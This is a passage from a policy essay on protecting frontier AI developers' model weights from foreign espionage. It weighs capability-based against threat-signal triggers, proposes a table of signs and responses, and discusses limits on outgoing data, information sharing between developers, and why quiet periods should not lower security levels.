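Developers can avoid most of these problems by tying security to what their models can do, as their published policies already do. A company can test its own model, but it can only guess whether a foreign government has ordered its spies to target the company. Foreign spies can't easily fake the test results, and a company can forecast its next model's abilities early enough to plan a secure building. Thiergart and colleagues design SL5 mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, whether or not there is evidence that anyone has attacked that developer.

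Anthropic's delayed training run is an example of acting without a sign. Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives the main purpose of the delay as improving alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". It also rules out both an incident and "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". If Anthropic had waited for evidence of a theft, it would have started the training run in November with the weaker protections.

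But capability triggers can also come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present path, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5. Anthropic has already declared that it meets its own threshold for accelerating research, while the reported reviews place it around SL3. And if a policy requires SL4 only when the whole industry adopts it together, a company can cross the capability threshold without having to build SL4 security.

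Two developers with equally capable models can also face different threats. One may have angered a government by arming its enemy, or hired someone a foreign service already controls. Capability test scores don't show these differences, or whether the attackers want weights, training methods or the policy team's emails.

On balance, capability should determine the basic security level and the slow preparations, because both need years of notice. Signs of targeting are more useful for decisions a company can carry out in weeks or months, such as whether to switch on prepared protections, which assets to guard first, and whether to delay a training run until protections are in place. Even an excellent warning is less useful to a developer with weaker preparations.

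### Triggers written in advance

A company that interprets a sign only after seeing it will be tempted to choose the meaning that suits its plans. The security team should therefore write down in advance how likely each kind of event is if the company is a priority target, and how likely it is if the company is not. The team should also write down what the company will do at each level of confidence that it is a target. Staff can revise the estimates when an event occurs, but they should record the old ones and explain the change.

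The review group needs someone from each team that holds part of the evidence, including the teams that filter email, ban accounts, hire staff and manage suppliers. At least one member needs a security clearance to receive classified warnings. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want. The head of research should therefore be able to challenge the group's findings but not veto them alone.

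The former intelligence staff whom OpenAI and Anthropic have hired are natural members, though their careers may make them quick to suspect spying. People who sell advice on espionage have a similar bias. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, who believes that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. An outside member with no stake in the answer could help by arguing for the mundane explanation at every meeting.

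None of the three developers' published policies matches combinations of signs with actions. The following table proposes actions for each combination, based on how strongly it distinguishes priority targets from other companies.

| Signs | What they suggest | Action |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings, mass phishing in the company's name, widespread scans, distillation | Little beyond the starting estimate | Log them, fix weaknesses, compare numbers with other developers |
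| One narrow phishing campaign, or one offer from an untraceable consultancy | Somebody may have chosen the company | Warn the people approached, search for earlier contacts, ask other developers within days |
| The same attacker returns with a new method, or a stranger asks about an unreleased project | Sustained interest | Restrict access to whatever the attacker asked about, sweep meeting rooms, order parts with long lead times |
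| Connected signs in several channels, or a private government warning about a large operation | The company may well be a priority target | Hold an emergency review, restrict data leaving the weight servers, recalculate p and begin the next level if it passes the threshold |
| An unexplained intruder opens an internal decoy, or investigators find an agent on the staff | The present level may have failed, whoever is responsible | Treat it as a breach, isolate the weights, delay risky training runs |
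| A reliable document shows a top power assigning a large team to the company for years | The company is a priority target | Declare any level below SL5 obsolete and switch on the strongest protection available |

The situation in the last row could leave a company with no adequate security level to move to. It would then have to decide whether to keep the model at all, or ask the government for help. Nevo suggests building small, highly secure prototype centres as "emergency" homes for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

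Staff should also match their response to the attackers' apparent purpose. If attackers repeatedly target the policy team, staff should better protect email and outside contacts before spending money on the servers that store model weights.

### Measures for the waiting period

A developer can put some protections in place much faster than it can construct a new building. RAND's list of urgent measures includes keeping the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Dean assumes that about a thousand employees at a leading American developer could work with the weights in 2024, whereas some of RAND's experts wanted a number in the low tens. If each person independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for a foreign service, the chance of at least one such person would be 39 per cent among a thousand people and 1.5 per cent among thirty. Other experts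 told RAND that such a deep cut was neither necessary nor feasible, and researchers who lost access would certainly work more slowly.

A limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. Dean assumes a theft of about two terabytes, which a thief could copy in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. If hardware let only one gigabyte a day leave the servers, the same theft would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The servers must still send answers to customers, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's outputs that would slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 towards SL4. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could limit outputs without harming legitimate use. The limit would not protect training methods,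 because they take up so little data. Dean assumes that a month's most important secrets fit into ten kilobytes of text.

Under the decision rule, very little evidence is enough to justify measures like these. If removing spare copies cost $10 million and cut the chance of theft by only 0.02, it would break even at a p of 2.5 per cent. A leading developer should therefore have taken such measures already, and should keep the more painful restrictions for when signs appear.

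### Sharing signs between developers

A developer that doesn't share the signs it sees may miss a pattern that several companies could see together. NSA, CISA and FBI found that the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation spread their activity across several providers so that no single provider would notice it. Spies could do the same with job offers, approaching two engineers at each of five developers instead of ten at one.

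The Cipher Brief's opinion piece proposes an information-sharing centre for AI companies, and recommends that intelligence agencies pass on signs of targeting through both classified and unclassified channels. Nevo wants regular and emergency government reports on threats to AI systems, and faster security clearances for key staff. Developers could begin by sharing less sensitive material, such as the names of fake consultancies, the questions recruiters asked, and the number of serious approaches per thousand employees. Each report should name its original source where possible, so that nobody counts the same tip twice. Lawyers would have to settle what competitors may exchange, but a fake recruiter's name reveals nothing about prices or products.

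### Why silence should never lower the level

A developer may see no further signs for a long time after an upgrade. Suppose it upgraded at a belief of 57 per cent and faces the stealthy attacker from the earlier illustration. Each quiet quarter multiplies the odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.8, so a quiet year lowers the belief only to about 51 per cent. The belief would take eleven quiet quarters to fall below the 40 per cent threshold, even if each quarter provided independent evidence.

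If staff had assumed a noisy attacker, two quiet quarters would have lowered their estimate to 25 per cent, and the upgrade would have seemed unnecessary. An attacker who knew this could stop for six months. The company could dismantle its protections in a few weeks but then need years to restore them. It should therefore lower its estimate after a quiet period, as Bayes' rule requires, but never lower its security level for that reason alone.

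Other evidence can justify a reduction. As RAND points out, a company that publishes a model's weights no longer has a reason to guard its own copies of them. A company might also relax a burdensome restriction if tests showed that a less burdensome one stopped the same attacks. In both cases the review group can check the reason directly rather than guess what a foreign service has stopped doing.
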